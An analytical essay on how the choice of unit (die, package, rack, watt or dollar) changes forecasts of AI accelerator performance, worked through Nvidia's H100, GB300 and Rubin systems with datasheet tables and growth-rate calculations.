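# Choosing the unit for AI hardware trend forecasts: die, package, rack, watt or dollar

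## What a hardware forecast counts

AI accelerators are processors built to do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so researchers, investors and governments try to forecast how much of it there will be in two, five or ten years. Most of them extend a historical trend.

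Forecasters have tracked arithmetic speed per piece of silicon, per packaged chip, per rack, per watt and per dollar. Since about 2024, much of the gain has come from joining more silicon together, and these trends have diverged. Extending one of them can now give a quite different forecast from extending another.

The running example here compares Nvidia's H100, from 2022, with its GB300, from 2025. "H100" here means the module Nvidia sells as the SXM. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card, which has about three quarters of the module's arithmetic speed and at most half its power. "GB300" could mean one GPU, two or 72, because Nvidia combines two Blackwell Ultra GPUs with one ordinary processor to make a "superchip", and puts 36 superchips into a cabinet called the GB300 NVL72. Here, "GB300" means one GPU as installed in that cabinet, and "GB300 NVL72" means the whole cabinet.

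### From die to data centre

Chip factories print circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, typically 300 millimetres across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. They then cut each wafer into individual pieces called dies. The lithography machine that prints the circuits can expose only a limited area at once, which limits the size of a die. Once a die reaches that limit, designers can still make it faster with denser transistors, better circuits or arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits, but they can't make it bigger.

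The alternative is to use more dies. A package is the unit that companies sell as one chip or GPU, and it may hold several dies. The H100 package holds one compute die. According to Nvidia, every product in the Blackwell generation, including the GB300, joins two dies of the maximum size through a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, and software treats the pair as one processor. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists a package with four dies, Rubin Ultra, for 2027.

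The package also adds stacks of memory dies, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the compute dies and supply them with data. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) counts five stacks on the H100 and eight on the first Blackwell GPU. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

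A server puts several packages on a board with ordinary processors (CPUs), network cards, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's NVLink connections join the eight packages in the standard H100 server into a fast-link group (the industry's term is "scale-up domain"), a set of accelerators whose links to one another are much faster than the ordinary data-centre network. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 450 gigabytes per second of fast-link bandwidth for each H100, nine times the 50 gigabytes per second it has on the ordinary network.

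A rack is a cabinet of equipment. Buyers of H100 servers put several in one rack, but the fast links only connect GPUs within the same server. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack-scale system, designed and sold as one machine. Sun describes 18 trays with four GPUs and two CPUs each. Further trays hold switch chips that connect all 72 GPUs with fast links. The system also needs liquid cooling, and power shelves that can absorb the surge when all the GPUs start work at once.

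| Level | What it adds | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | silicon area for arithmetic | one per package | two per package |
| Package | memory stacks, links between dies | five memory stacks | eight memory stacks |
| Server or tray | CPUs, network cards, power supply | eight packages | four packages |
| Fast-link group | fast links and switches | eight packages, one server | 72 packages, one rack |
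| Data centre | wider network, cooling plant, grid connection, building | many servers | many racks |

Nothing at the last level raises the rated arithmetic speed, but all of it costs money and uses power. Any figure "per dollar" or "per watt" therefore depends on which levels the analyst includes. Epoch AI estimated that four chip designers spent roughly $53 billion on components in 2025. That sum covers dies, packaging, memory and boards, but not switches, CPUs, cooling or buildings.

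### Speed on paper and work done

Accelerators are usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. Peak FLOP/s is the maximum rate listed on the specification sheet for a given number format, which is the number of bits that represent each number, usually 16, 8 or 4. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

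Nvidia's datasheet lists figures twice as high, marked with an asterisk. The starred figures are for sparse computation, in which the hardware skips multiplications by zero when a model's zeros fall in a fixed pattern. The unstarred, or dense, figures are for computation without this skipping. Comparing an old chip's dense figure with its successor's sparse one doubles the apparent growth. Halving every starred figure doesn't reliably correct this, because on the GB300 NVL72 the sparse 4-bit figure is only a third higher than the dense one.

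Number formats raise a similar problem, because a chip that runs 4-bit arithmetic will look much faster than an older chip at 8 bits even if its circuits are no better. Total Processing Performance (TPP) corrects for this by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip's designer has favoured one format, though, TPP differs between formats, and the analyst has to say which one they used. TPP is one of the measures in US export controls, which set performance thresholds for chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, applies those thresholds to the models Nvidia might sell to China.

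Analysts who add up different chips often convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. This is convenient, but it ignores everything about a chip except its peak arithmetic speed. For example, the H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The chip sales table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the two models in the same row and counts each as one H100-equivalent.

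Buyers want usable compute, the amount of a stated kind of AI work that hardware completes per second under stated conditions. Utilisation, the share of peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves, links usable compute to the specification sheet. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on forecasting, gives three reasons why utilisation falls short of 100%: data arrives too slowly, the work does not divide evenly among processors, and software fails to exploit the hardware. Its example is that ten GPUs rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s each deliver less than 100 trillion FLOP/s together.

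Usable compute is peak FLOP/s times utilisation, so the two would grow at the same rate if utilisation were the same for every chip and every task. That assumption fails worst for text generation.

### Prefill, decode and the memory limit

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip must read the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far.

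The roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to both phases, states the limit in one line:

attainable speed = the lower of P and B × I

P is peak FLOP/s, B is memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the task performs for each byte it reads. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a task needs about 590 operations per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy.

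Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte weights runs on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. In the ten-user case, each user's cache fills one gigabyte. The other two cases leave out the cache and the smaller operations.

| Task | Data to read | Time to read it | Time for the arithmetic | Share of peak FLOP/s used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
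| Decode, one user, one token | 70 GB | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.3% |
| Decode, ten users, one token each | 80 GB | 23.9 ms | 0.7 ms | 3% |
| Prefill, prompt of 4,000 tokens | 70 GB | 20.9 ms | 283 ms | near 100% at best |

A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would halve the prefill time but hardly change the decode time. Serving ten users together helps a lot, because one pass through the weights produces ten tokens. But each user needs a separate cache, and ten caches fill the memory. Even with more memory, utilisation in this example would stay under a quarter however many users shared the weights, because reading each user's one-gigabyte cache takes 0.3 milliseconds and the arithmetic for their token takes only 0.07.

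Models and simulations of real designs agree with the rough size of these numbers. *LIMINAL* (2025), an analytical model of decode, finds that small groups of users use 1% or less of the arithmetic capacity. *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with half its cores removed and found that decode slowed by only 22%. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates decode utilisation at a single-digit percentage and calls the phase memory-bound on all practical hardware. The claim about all practical hardware is a little too strong, because with short conversations and several hundred simultaneous users, the caches are small, each read of the weights serves many tokens, and arithmetic can become the limit.

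Forecasting memory bandwidth instead of FLOP/s leaves the same problem, because the bandwidth on a specification sheet is also a peak figure. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed single-user decode on four Nvidia GPUs with models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The L4, a small and cheap GPU, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100's peak bandwidth is eleven times the L4's, but its measured bandwidth was a little under four times as high. Small models, a single user and a single software set-up suit a large GPU badly, so the 27% is no guide to a busy data centre. The test does show that a GPU with a higher peak bandwidth can use a smaller share of it.

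Links between packages matter once a model outgrows a single package. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs a terabyte of memory. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes, so the model has to be spread over at least two servers and send part of its traffic over the ordinary network. The 72 GPUs of a GB300 NVL72 have about 20 terabytes in total and are all connected by fast links. Packages that share a model exchange results as it generates each token, and Ma and Patterson point out that these messages are small and frequent, so latency matters more than bandwidth.

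This matters because memory, links and arithmetic have not improved at the same rate. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. AI work uses shorter number formats, which have also gained speed from using fewer bits per number, so the gap for AI is probably wider. Designers of decode chips have responded by shifting the balance toward memory bandwidth. According to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026), these designs share the premise that a watt used for memory bandwidth yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic. The choice of measure can also change a growth rate substantially. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) compares that figure, which is for running AI agents, with 2.6× for 8-bit arithmetic.

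### From a trend to a forecast

Computing power tends to grow by a roughly constant factor each year, so forecasters work with logarithms. Suppose capacity goes from 100 to 250 to 625 in successive years. The increases are 150 and 375, which look like acceleration, but the base-10 logarithms are 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, which lie on a straight line. Real data scatter around such a line. The forecaster fits the one that passes closest to the points and extends it:

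log C(t) = log C(0) + t × log g

C(t) is capacity after t years and g is the growth factor per year. Many sources state a doubling time instead, and the conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 2.5 times a year gives nine months, and 3.3 times a year gives seven. Both pairs appear in Epoch AI's work, for different things. In Epoch AI's *AI chips* the slower rate describes capacity sold each quarter since 2024. The faster one describes all the capacity accumulated since 2022, a period that includes a surge in 2023. If sales went on growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the accumulated total would gradually sink towards 2.5-fold as well.

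Small differences in annual growth compound quickly. Growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies capacity by 119 over four years, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by 39. Errors in converting between growth rates and doubling times can distort a forecast in a similar way. Epoch AI's introduction to AI chips states that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% each year and doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because 40% a year means doubling in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years means 29% a year. Over five years, efficiency would grow 5.4-fold at 40% a year and 3.6-fold at 29%.

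Extending a fitted trend line assumes that whatever caused the past growth will continue at the same pace. The line doesn't identify those causes, but the choice of unit determines which ones the forecast depends on.

### One total and several routes to it

The different units are all ways of dividing up the same hardware:

total capacity = packages × capacity per package
= racks × capacity per rack
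= watts × capacity per watt
= dollars × capacity per dollar

This is an accounting identity, true by definition as long as the data are consistent. The rows below, from Epoch AI's sales table, illustrate it for the last quarter of 2024. They cover Google's TPU v6e accelerator and Nvidia's H100 and H200 combined. Watts are rated power, the maximum sustained power each chip is designed to draw.

| Unit | TPU v6e: amount sold | H100-equivalents per unit | H100/H200: amount sold | H100-equivalents per unit |
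|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 173,436 | 0.93 | 681,252 | 1 |
| Megawatts | 65.9 | 2,441 | 476.9 | 1,429 |
| Million dollars | 704 | 229 | 17,031 | 40 |

Multiply across and each line gives about 161,000 H100-equivalents for the TPU and 681,000 for the Nvidia chips. Yet the TPU comes out 7% behind per package, 1.7 times ahead per watt and 5.7 times ahead per dollar. (Google designs the TPU largely for its own use, so its cost of about $4,000 presumably contains much less profit margin than the $25,000 Epoch AI assumes for an H100.)

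Epoch AI calculates the watts and the dollars by multiplying its estimate of chips sold by a fixed figure per chip, so the agreement between the lines is not evidence that the total is right. The estimate of chips sold is uncertain, with a range of roughly 118,000 to 242,000 for the TPU. Checking the total requires a quantity observed separately, such as the power connected at known sites.

The identity means that a trend in capacity per unit is not enough for a forecast on its own. Someone who extends capacity per package must also forecast how many packages factories will make, and someone who extends capacity per watt must also forecast how much power data centres will connect. The two growth factors multiply. Epoch AI estimates that speed per chip has grown roughly 1.6 times a year since 2015. If that held while newly sold capacity grew 2.5 times a year, the number of packages would have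 to grow by 2.5 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.56 times a year. Epoch AI also reports that capacity per watt and capacity per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a forecast of spending on chips is nearly a forecast of their power demand.

Joining silicon together makes forecasts in different units diverge. A factory might make a million identical dies one year and sell each in its own package, then make a million more of the same dies the next year and put two in every package. Speed per package has doubled, but speed per die has not changed. If the new package also draws twice the power and costs twice as much, speed per watt and per dollar have not changed either. The factory now ships 500,000 packages, so the total speed it ships is the same. A forecaster who multiplies the doubled speed per package by last year's million packages gets twice the correct total.

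The same thing happens when the unit is a whole system. Nvidia advertises the GB300 NVL72 as having 70 times the inference speed of an H100 server. That compares 72 packages with eight, so a factor of nine comes from the number of packages. It also compares 4-bit arithmetic with 8-bit, since the H100 has no 4-bit mode. The rest of the gain combines the effect of a second die in each package with any improvement in the dies themselves.

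A regression line smooths these steps into steady growth. One doubling of the dies per package adds 19% a year to growth measured end to end over four years, and 9% over eight. Extending the line assumes further doublings at the same pace. Rubin Ultra's four dies would supply one of them. The next would take eight dies, and past data on package speed cannot show whether engineers can build a package that holds, powers and cools that many.

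## Trends from specification sheets: die, package and rack

Specification sheets provide the longest records of AI hardware. Manufacturers publish a peak speed, memory size and rated power for nearly every accelerator they sell, so a researcher can build a series back to 2007 without testing any hardware. Most of these series use the package, or whatever the manufacturer sold as one chip, as their unit. Even so, their growth rates range from about 20% to 138% a year, because researchers chose different number formats and included different chips.

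### Speed per chip

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) is the usual reference. It compares datasheet figures for 47 accelerators that appeared in notable machine-learning experiments from 2010 to 2023 with those for another 1,948 GPUs. It found that peak speed with 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years, or 35% growth a year. Memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years, or 19% growth a year. The AI accelerators were faster than the typical GPU of their time, but the two groups improved at nearly the same pace.

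The study has 32-bit speeds for 45 of its 47 chips, so the series is long and nearly complete. But 32-bit speed is a poor guide to AI speed because developers have moved to shorter number formats. Nvidia's L40 had the highest 32-bit speed in the study, at 90 trillion operations per second. The H100 reached about 66 trillion at 32 bits but 990 trillion at 16 bits.

Most of that difference comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which multiplied two four-by-four grids of 16-bit numbers and added a third, completing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one clock cycle. Epoch AI found that the average chip ran about 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times faster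 with 8-bit numbers. For the H100, the factors were 15 and 30. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of growth at the 32-bit rate. Epoch AI reported these gains separately because it had too few chips with tensor cores to fit a trend (eight at 16 bits, ten at 8 bits).

Epoch AI has since published other rates. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, put growth at 36% a year with 16-bit numbers, and again treated tensor cores and shorter formats as additional improvements. Epoch AI's post introducing its hardware database gives about 20% a year for "raw" operations but does not specify the format. The newest rate, from November 2026, is 1.6 times a year since 2015, which the previous section used. It is probably higher because it includes tensor cores and the move to 8 bits. The database has a field for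 each chip's fastest speed in any format of 8 bits or wider, and using that field would include both.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 data-centre GPUs, all from Nvidia, released from 2007 to 2025. At 16 bits they found growth of 62% a year, or 69% if they counted only the fastest GPU of each year. The growth rate in "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is well above both. For its 2024 version, Nvidia compared the P100 of 2016 with the B200 of 2024, each in the shortest format it supports, and found a thousandfold gain in eight years.

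| What the series counts | Growth a year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| "Raw" operations, without tensor cores or shorter formats | about 20% | 2.5 |
| 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores | 35% | 4.5 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, with tensor cores as a separate gain | 36% | 4.7 |
| Machine-learning speed per chip since 2015 | about 60% | 10 |
| 16-bit arithmetic including tensor cores, 102 Nvidia GPUs | 62% | 11 |
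| The same, fastest GPU of each year only | 69% | 14 |
| Shortest available format, with sparsity (Huang's law) | 138% | 76 |

All seven rows describe speed per chip. The 2023 study's range of 2.1 to 2.6 years for a doubling means growth of 31% to 39% a year. This statistical uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty about definitions, which a forecaster leaves out by quoting only that range.

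Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their 62% is so far above Epoch AI's 36%. Epoch AI's data include many devices that few AI companies use, and Epoch AI separates tensor cores from ordinary ones. The separation alone could account for most of the gap. Hardware support for 16-bit numbers arrived in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, and together they raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold near the middle of an 18-year period. With evenly spaced data, a jump of that size at the midpoint raises the annual growth factor from a regression by about 21%. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.21 gives 1.65, slightly more than the 1.62 that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

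They pool the two kinds of core because both compete for the same area on the die, so a designer gives up some of one to get more of the other. This seems right for describing the past, since people who bought the new chips did get the extra speed, but it is riskier for forecasting. Anyone who extends the 62% line assumes another tenfold jump of this kind over the next 18 years. Shorter number formats are unlikely to supply it, because Epoch AI points out that designers had captured most of the easy gains from them by 2025, and 4-bit formats can hardly shrink further. The lower rate has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that designers will never find another large one-off improvement.

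Huang's law is the easiest trend to break into separate factors. The P100 is rated at 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and the B200, eight years later, at 20,000 trillion at 4 bits with sparsity. Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2, the shorter format for 4, and the B200's second die for another 2. That leaves a factor of about 66 for the individual die, or 69% a year, which includes the gain from tensor cores introduced during that period.

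Both research groups find that memory has grown more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew 23% a year across all 102 GPUs and 30% a year for the fastest of each year. From H100 to GB300, however, bandwidth per package rose by a factor of 2.4, from 3.35 to 8 terabytes per second, while 8-bit speed rose by a factor of 2.5. Nvidia added memory stacks as it added silicon, so the ratio of bandwidth to 8-bit speed hardly changed.

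### What the data treat as one chip

Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database, which succeeded the 2023 collection, covers over 180 accelerators. It includes GPUs and TPUs that developers used to train a notable AI model or that a major cloud company rents out for machine learning, plus some whose makers clearly intended them for AI. It excludes ordinary processors. Each accelerator counts once in a fitted trend, regardless of how many units its maker sold, which is why Del Sozzo and colleagues complain that rarely used devices have too much influence.

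Their own selection has a similar problem. Of their 102 GPUs, 60 have rated power between 200 and 300 watts, because a standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts. Many of these are mid-range products that Nvidia never meant to be its fastest. The series with one GPU a year excludes them, but it contains only 18 GPUs.

Each record in Epoch AI's database covers one named product, so the H100 module and the slower H100 card have separate records. Products differ in what they physically contain. Epoch AI defines die size as the area of "the processing chip" and memory size as the amount "per board". The 2023 study lists a die size of 1,122 square millimetres for Nvidia's K80, a product of the early 2010s. This is the combined area of the two dies on the K80 board. A single die could not be that large, because the lithography machine can expose at most 858 square millimetres.

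Del Sozzo and colleagues also count a product with several dies as one GPU, so the dataset already contained two-die products, such as the K80, before Blackwell. The K80's dies exchanged data through a fairly slow switch on the board, and a program could use them more easily as two GPUs than as one. Blackwell's two dies work as one processor, so the meaning of "one chip" in the dataset has changed over time.

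The same GPU can also have different speeds in different systems. Del Sozzo and colleagues derive a speed of 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the B300, the Blackwell Ultra GPU, from Nvidia's eight-GPU server. SemiAnalysis lists the same model at 5,000 trillion in the GB300 NVL72, where it has a higher power limit. That 11% difference is larger than a year's growth in speed per die between the H100 and the GB300.

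A series compiled by hand from datasheets can also mislead when a chipmaker reduces a chip's speed in one number format. Epoch AI's 2023 study used integer arithmetic as its 8-bit format. Nvidia rates the GB200 NVL72 at 720 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations per second but the newer GB300 system at only 24 quadrillion, because it removed integer capacity to make room for faster 4-bit arithmetic. In a series of 8-bit integer speeds, each GPU in the GB300 system would appear about six times slower than an H100. Epoch AI's newer field avoids this by using the fastest format of 8 bits or more, which for the GB300 is 8-bit floating point.

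Sparse figures cause mistakes even when the person compiling the data has picked a sensible number format. SemiAnalysis reports that 8-bit speed did not change between the GB200 and the GB300, and Nvidia rates both racks at 720 quadrillion operations per second with sparsity. Yet a table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for the B200 and 10 quadrillion for the B300. This looks like a doubling, but the first figure is dense and the second is almost certainly sparse.

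### The same products per die and per square millimetre

Each of the GB300's two dies performs half of its 5,000 trillion dense operations per second. The next table shows the same calculation for the H100, the GB300 and Rubin, Blackwell Ultra's successor, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026. The Rubin speeds come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, which reproduces Nvidia's specification table. The die and transistor counts come from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

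| Peak dense 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | H100 (2022) | GB300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per package | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Per compute die | 1,979 | 2,500 | 8,750 |
| Per billion transistors | 25 | 24 | 52 |

The GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 per package, which is growth of 36% a year over three years. That matches the historical trend almost exactly, so the package series shows nothing unusual. Per die, the GB300 is only 1.26 times as fast, which is growth of 8% a year. Each of its dies has 104 billion transistors, 1.3 times the H100's 80 billion, so speed per transistor was flat.

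The slow growth per die can be explained without assuming a permanent limit. Nvidia has both generations made on versions of the same 4-nanometre process, which left little room for more transistors per die. Nvidia also put much of its design effort into 4-bit arithmetic. Each GB300 die reaches 7,500 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, 3.8 times the H100's 8-bit speed. Rubin moves to a 3-nanometre process, and each of its dies is 3.5 times as fast as a GB300 die at 8 bits, with 1.6 times the transistors. Adding Rubin raises growth since 2022 from 8% to 45% a year per die, and from 36% to 72% a year per package.

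Three products are too few to fit a trend per die, so a forecaster would want the whole history. Over that longer period, counting one die instead of the whole package changes the growth rate only slightly. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the fastest GPU went from 0.35 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2007 to 2,250 trillion in 2025, which is 63% a year between those two points. Halving the 2025 figure to get one die lowers the rate to 57%. The second die accounts for nearly all the growth since 2022 but very little of the growth since 2007, so a trend line fitted to the long series barely shows the change in how Nvidia gets its gains.

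Counting dies works for Nvidia because its dies have been close to the maximum size for years, but it works badly for comparing companies. Other designers put many smaller dies in a package, partly because a defect then ruins less silicon, and they split arithmetic, memory and communication between different kinds of die. Their speed per die could fall while their product improved. Measuring speed per square millimetre solves this problem, and it also suits forecasts that start from the number of wafers factories can process.

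In the running example, gains per unit area are almost the same as gains per die. Nvidia designs Blackwell's dies at the size limit, so each should be close to 858 square millimetres. The die of the A100, the H100's predecessor, is 826 square millimetres. If the H100's die were the same size as the A100's, the gain at 8 bits would be 1.22 times per square millimetre, compared with 1.26 times per die. From the A100 in 2020 to the GB300 in 2025, speed rose 8.0 times per package, 4.0 times per die and about 3.9 times per square millimetre.

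US export rules use a version of this measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. One of the thresholds that Del Sozzo and colleagues describe is 5.92, and the A100's density is about 6.0. Putting two dies in one package doubles TPP but doesn't change density, so a company can't change its density by combining or splitting dies. Density still depends on the number format. If the GB300's dies are at the size limit, its density is about 23 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits.

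The main obstacle to a series per square millimetre is missing data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found die areas for every Nvidia generation up to Blackwell, but none for Blackwell Ultra. They add that Nvidia's public documents have become less detailed in recent generations and concentrate on AI performance. Die area also includes parts that aren't used. The full H100 design has 18,432 ordinary cores, but the products Nvidia sells have 16,896 or 14,592 enabled, because spare cores let Nvidia sell dies with defects. Forecasts based on wafer supply should include the idle area, since the factory has to print it anyway, but measures of how good the circuits are should exclude it.

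The B30A, a proposed single-die version of the B300 for the Chinese market, offers a rough test of whether the package matters in itself. It has about half the B300's speed. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same total peak speed and memory bandwidth. The extra cost arises because more packages need more boards, cables and switches. For a buyer who can order twice as many packages, the result is much closer to the equal cost that counting dies would suggest than to the twofold difference in speed per package.

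### Building a series of racks

A trend series for whole systems has only a few data points. It naturally starts with Nvidia's standard H100 server, because that server's eight GPUs form one fast-link group. The GB200 NVL72 replaced it at the top of the range in the Blackwell generation, followed by the GB300 NVL72 and the Vera Rubin NVL72. Speeds here are for dense operations, in quadrillions per second.

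| System | Generation | Packages | Compute dies | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2022 | 8 | 8 | 15.8 | none |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 144 | 360 | 720 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | 144 | 360 | 1,080 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 144 | 1,260 | 2,520 (training) |

Nvidia also lists a 4-bit inference figure of 3,600 for the Vera Rubin NVL72. The training figure is safer to compare with older systems because it is the usual double of the 8-bit speed, while the inference figure is not.

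Each step is the product of four factors: more packages, more dies per package, faster dies, and the extra speed from 4-bit numbers. The last factor is the ratio of 4-bit to 8-bit speed and starts at 1 for the H100.

| Step | Packages | Dies per package | 8-bit speed per die | Gain from 4-bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server to GB200 NVL72 | 9 | 2 | 1.26 | 2 | 45 |
| GB200 NVL72 to GB300 NVL72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
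| GB300 NVL72 to Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a 68-fold gain from the H100 server to the GB300 NVL72. Nvidia's advertised 70-fold gain comes from this figure. *NVIDIA GB300*, a page from SuperX, which sells these systems, rounds the rack's speed up to 1,100 quadrillion, which raises 68 to almost exactly 70. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors become sums, the larger number of packages accounts for 52% of the gain, 4-bit arithmetic for 26%, the second die for 16% and faster dies for 6%. A per-die series would have recorded only the gain from faster dies.

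The step to Vera Rubin, by contrast, keeps the number of packages and dies the same, and all the 8-bit gain comes from the dies. The factor of 0.67 reflects a fall in the ratio of 4-bit to 8-bit speed, from an unusual three on the GB300 to the normal two in Rubin's training figures. Rubin is still faster than the GB300 at 4 bits. A forecaster who followed only 4-bit speed would see growth by a factor of 1.5 and then 2.3, while one who followed only 8-bit speed would see no growth and then a factor of 3.5. Over the two steps together, both would see growth by a factor of about 3.5.

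The announced successor, Rubin Ultra, reverses the pattern again. Peake gives its four-die package a 4-bit speed of 100 quadrillion operations per second, twice the inference figure for the two-die Rubin, so speed per die would not change. Nvidia calls the rack NVL576, and 576 is most likely the number of dies, which would mean 144 packages. The rack would then be four times as fast as a Vera Rubin NVL72 because it would have twice as many packages, each with twice as many dies.

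That reading of "576" matters because Nvidia has changed what the number in its product names counts. It first announced the Vera Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting each die as a GPU. By the CES trade show in January 2026, according to Lockwood, Nvidia had gone back to using NVL72, for a rack with the same 72 packages. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* had said the NVL144 would be "far larger" than existing NVL72 racks. Multiplying Rubin Ultra's speed per package by 576 instead of 144 gives a total four times too high.

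### Which older system to compare with

The ninefold increase in packages depends entirely on starting from eight H100s, the number in one server. How many servers buyers put in a cabinet depends on how much power and cooling the building can supply to it. The next table keeps the GB300 NVL72 and its 8-bit speed fixed and changes only the older system.

| H100 system for comparison | H100s | GB300 NVL72 is faster by | Implied growth a year |
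|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 22.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Rack with two servers | 16 | 11.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Rack with four servers | 32 | 5.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Rack with eight servers | 64 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Same number of packages | 72 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |

Four more years of growth at 2.8 times a year would multiply speed by 64, while growth at 1.8 times a year would multiply it by 10. The right rate depends on what the forecast is for, so datasheets alone can't settle the choice. For a model too large for eight GPUs, the size of the fast-link group matters, so the server is a reasonable baseline. For someone planning how many cabinets fit in a hall, the baseline should be the number of H100s that hall could have held per cabinet. For a forecast of total capacity, the fair comparison uses equal numbers of packages or dies.

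Nvidia uses more than one of these baselines. The 70-fold figure compares one server with one rack. For training, Nvidia compares 4,096 H100 servers with 456 GB200 NVL72 racks, about 32,800 GPUs each, and projects that the newer cluster will be four times as fast. The training comparison is much easier to interpret because the GPU counts are nearly equal, although the result is a company projection.

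"Rack" doesn't mean the same thing for every manufacturer. Epoch AI notes that Google's own chip-to-chip links connected 1,024 TPU v3 accelerators, which is 14 times as many packages as a GB300 NVL72 contains and far more than fit in one cabinet. For the next generation, the TPU v4, Google used optical switches to cover the longer distances. A series of Google's largest linked systems would therefore start with over a thousand chips, years before Nvidia sold a group of 72, and would have no jump in 2024. Counting physical cabinets instead would split Google's systems into parts that Google never meant to work alone.

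Nvidia's H100 generation had a larger option than the eight-GPU server. Epoch AI describes the SuperPOD, a group of H100 servers connected by NVLink, though less tightly than the GPUs within each server. An analyst who starts the series with a SuperPOD instead would find a much smaller increase in the size of the fast-link group, or none.

The unit has no natural upper limit. Nvidia now markets a Vera Rubin "POD" of 40 racks with a peak of 60 exaflops (60 quintillion operations per second). This averages 1.5 exaflops per rack, under half the 3.6 exaflops of a single Vera Rubin NVL72 for inference, because many of the 40 racks hold other equipment. Each move to a larger unit, from server to rack to POD, adds a large one-off gain. But these gains alone can't explain Wccftech's headline about 40 million times more compute in ten years, because even the entire POD has only about 3 million times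 the compute of a single P100 package from 2016.

### How much weight these series can bear

Datasheets are useful evidence because they cover nearly two decades, anyone can check them, and every chip has a figure from the day it goes on sale. They also list arithmetic and memory separately, so a researcher can compare how fast each has grown, which a single benchmark score would obscure. Benchmarks are harder to compare over the same period, because those that ran on GPUs in 2007 are a poor guide to language model performance, and nobody can run today's largest models on a GPU with 1.5 gigabytes of memory.

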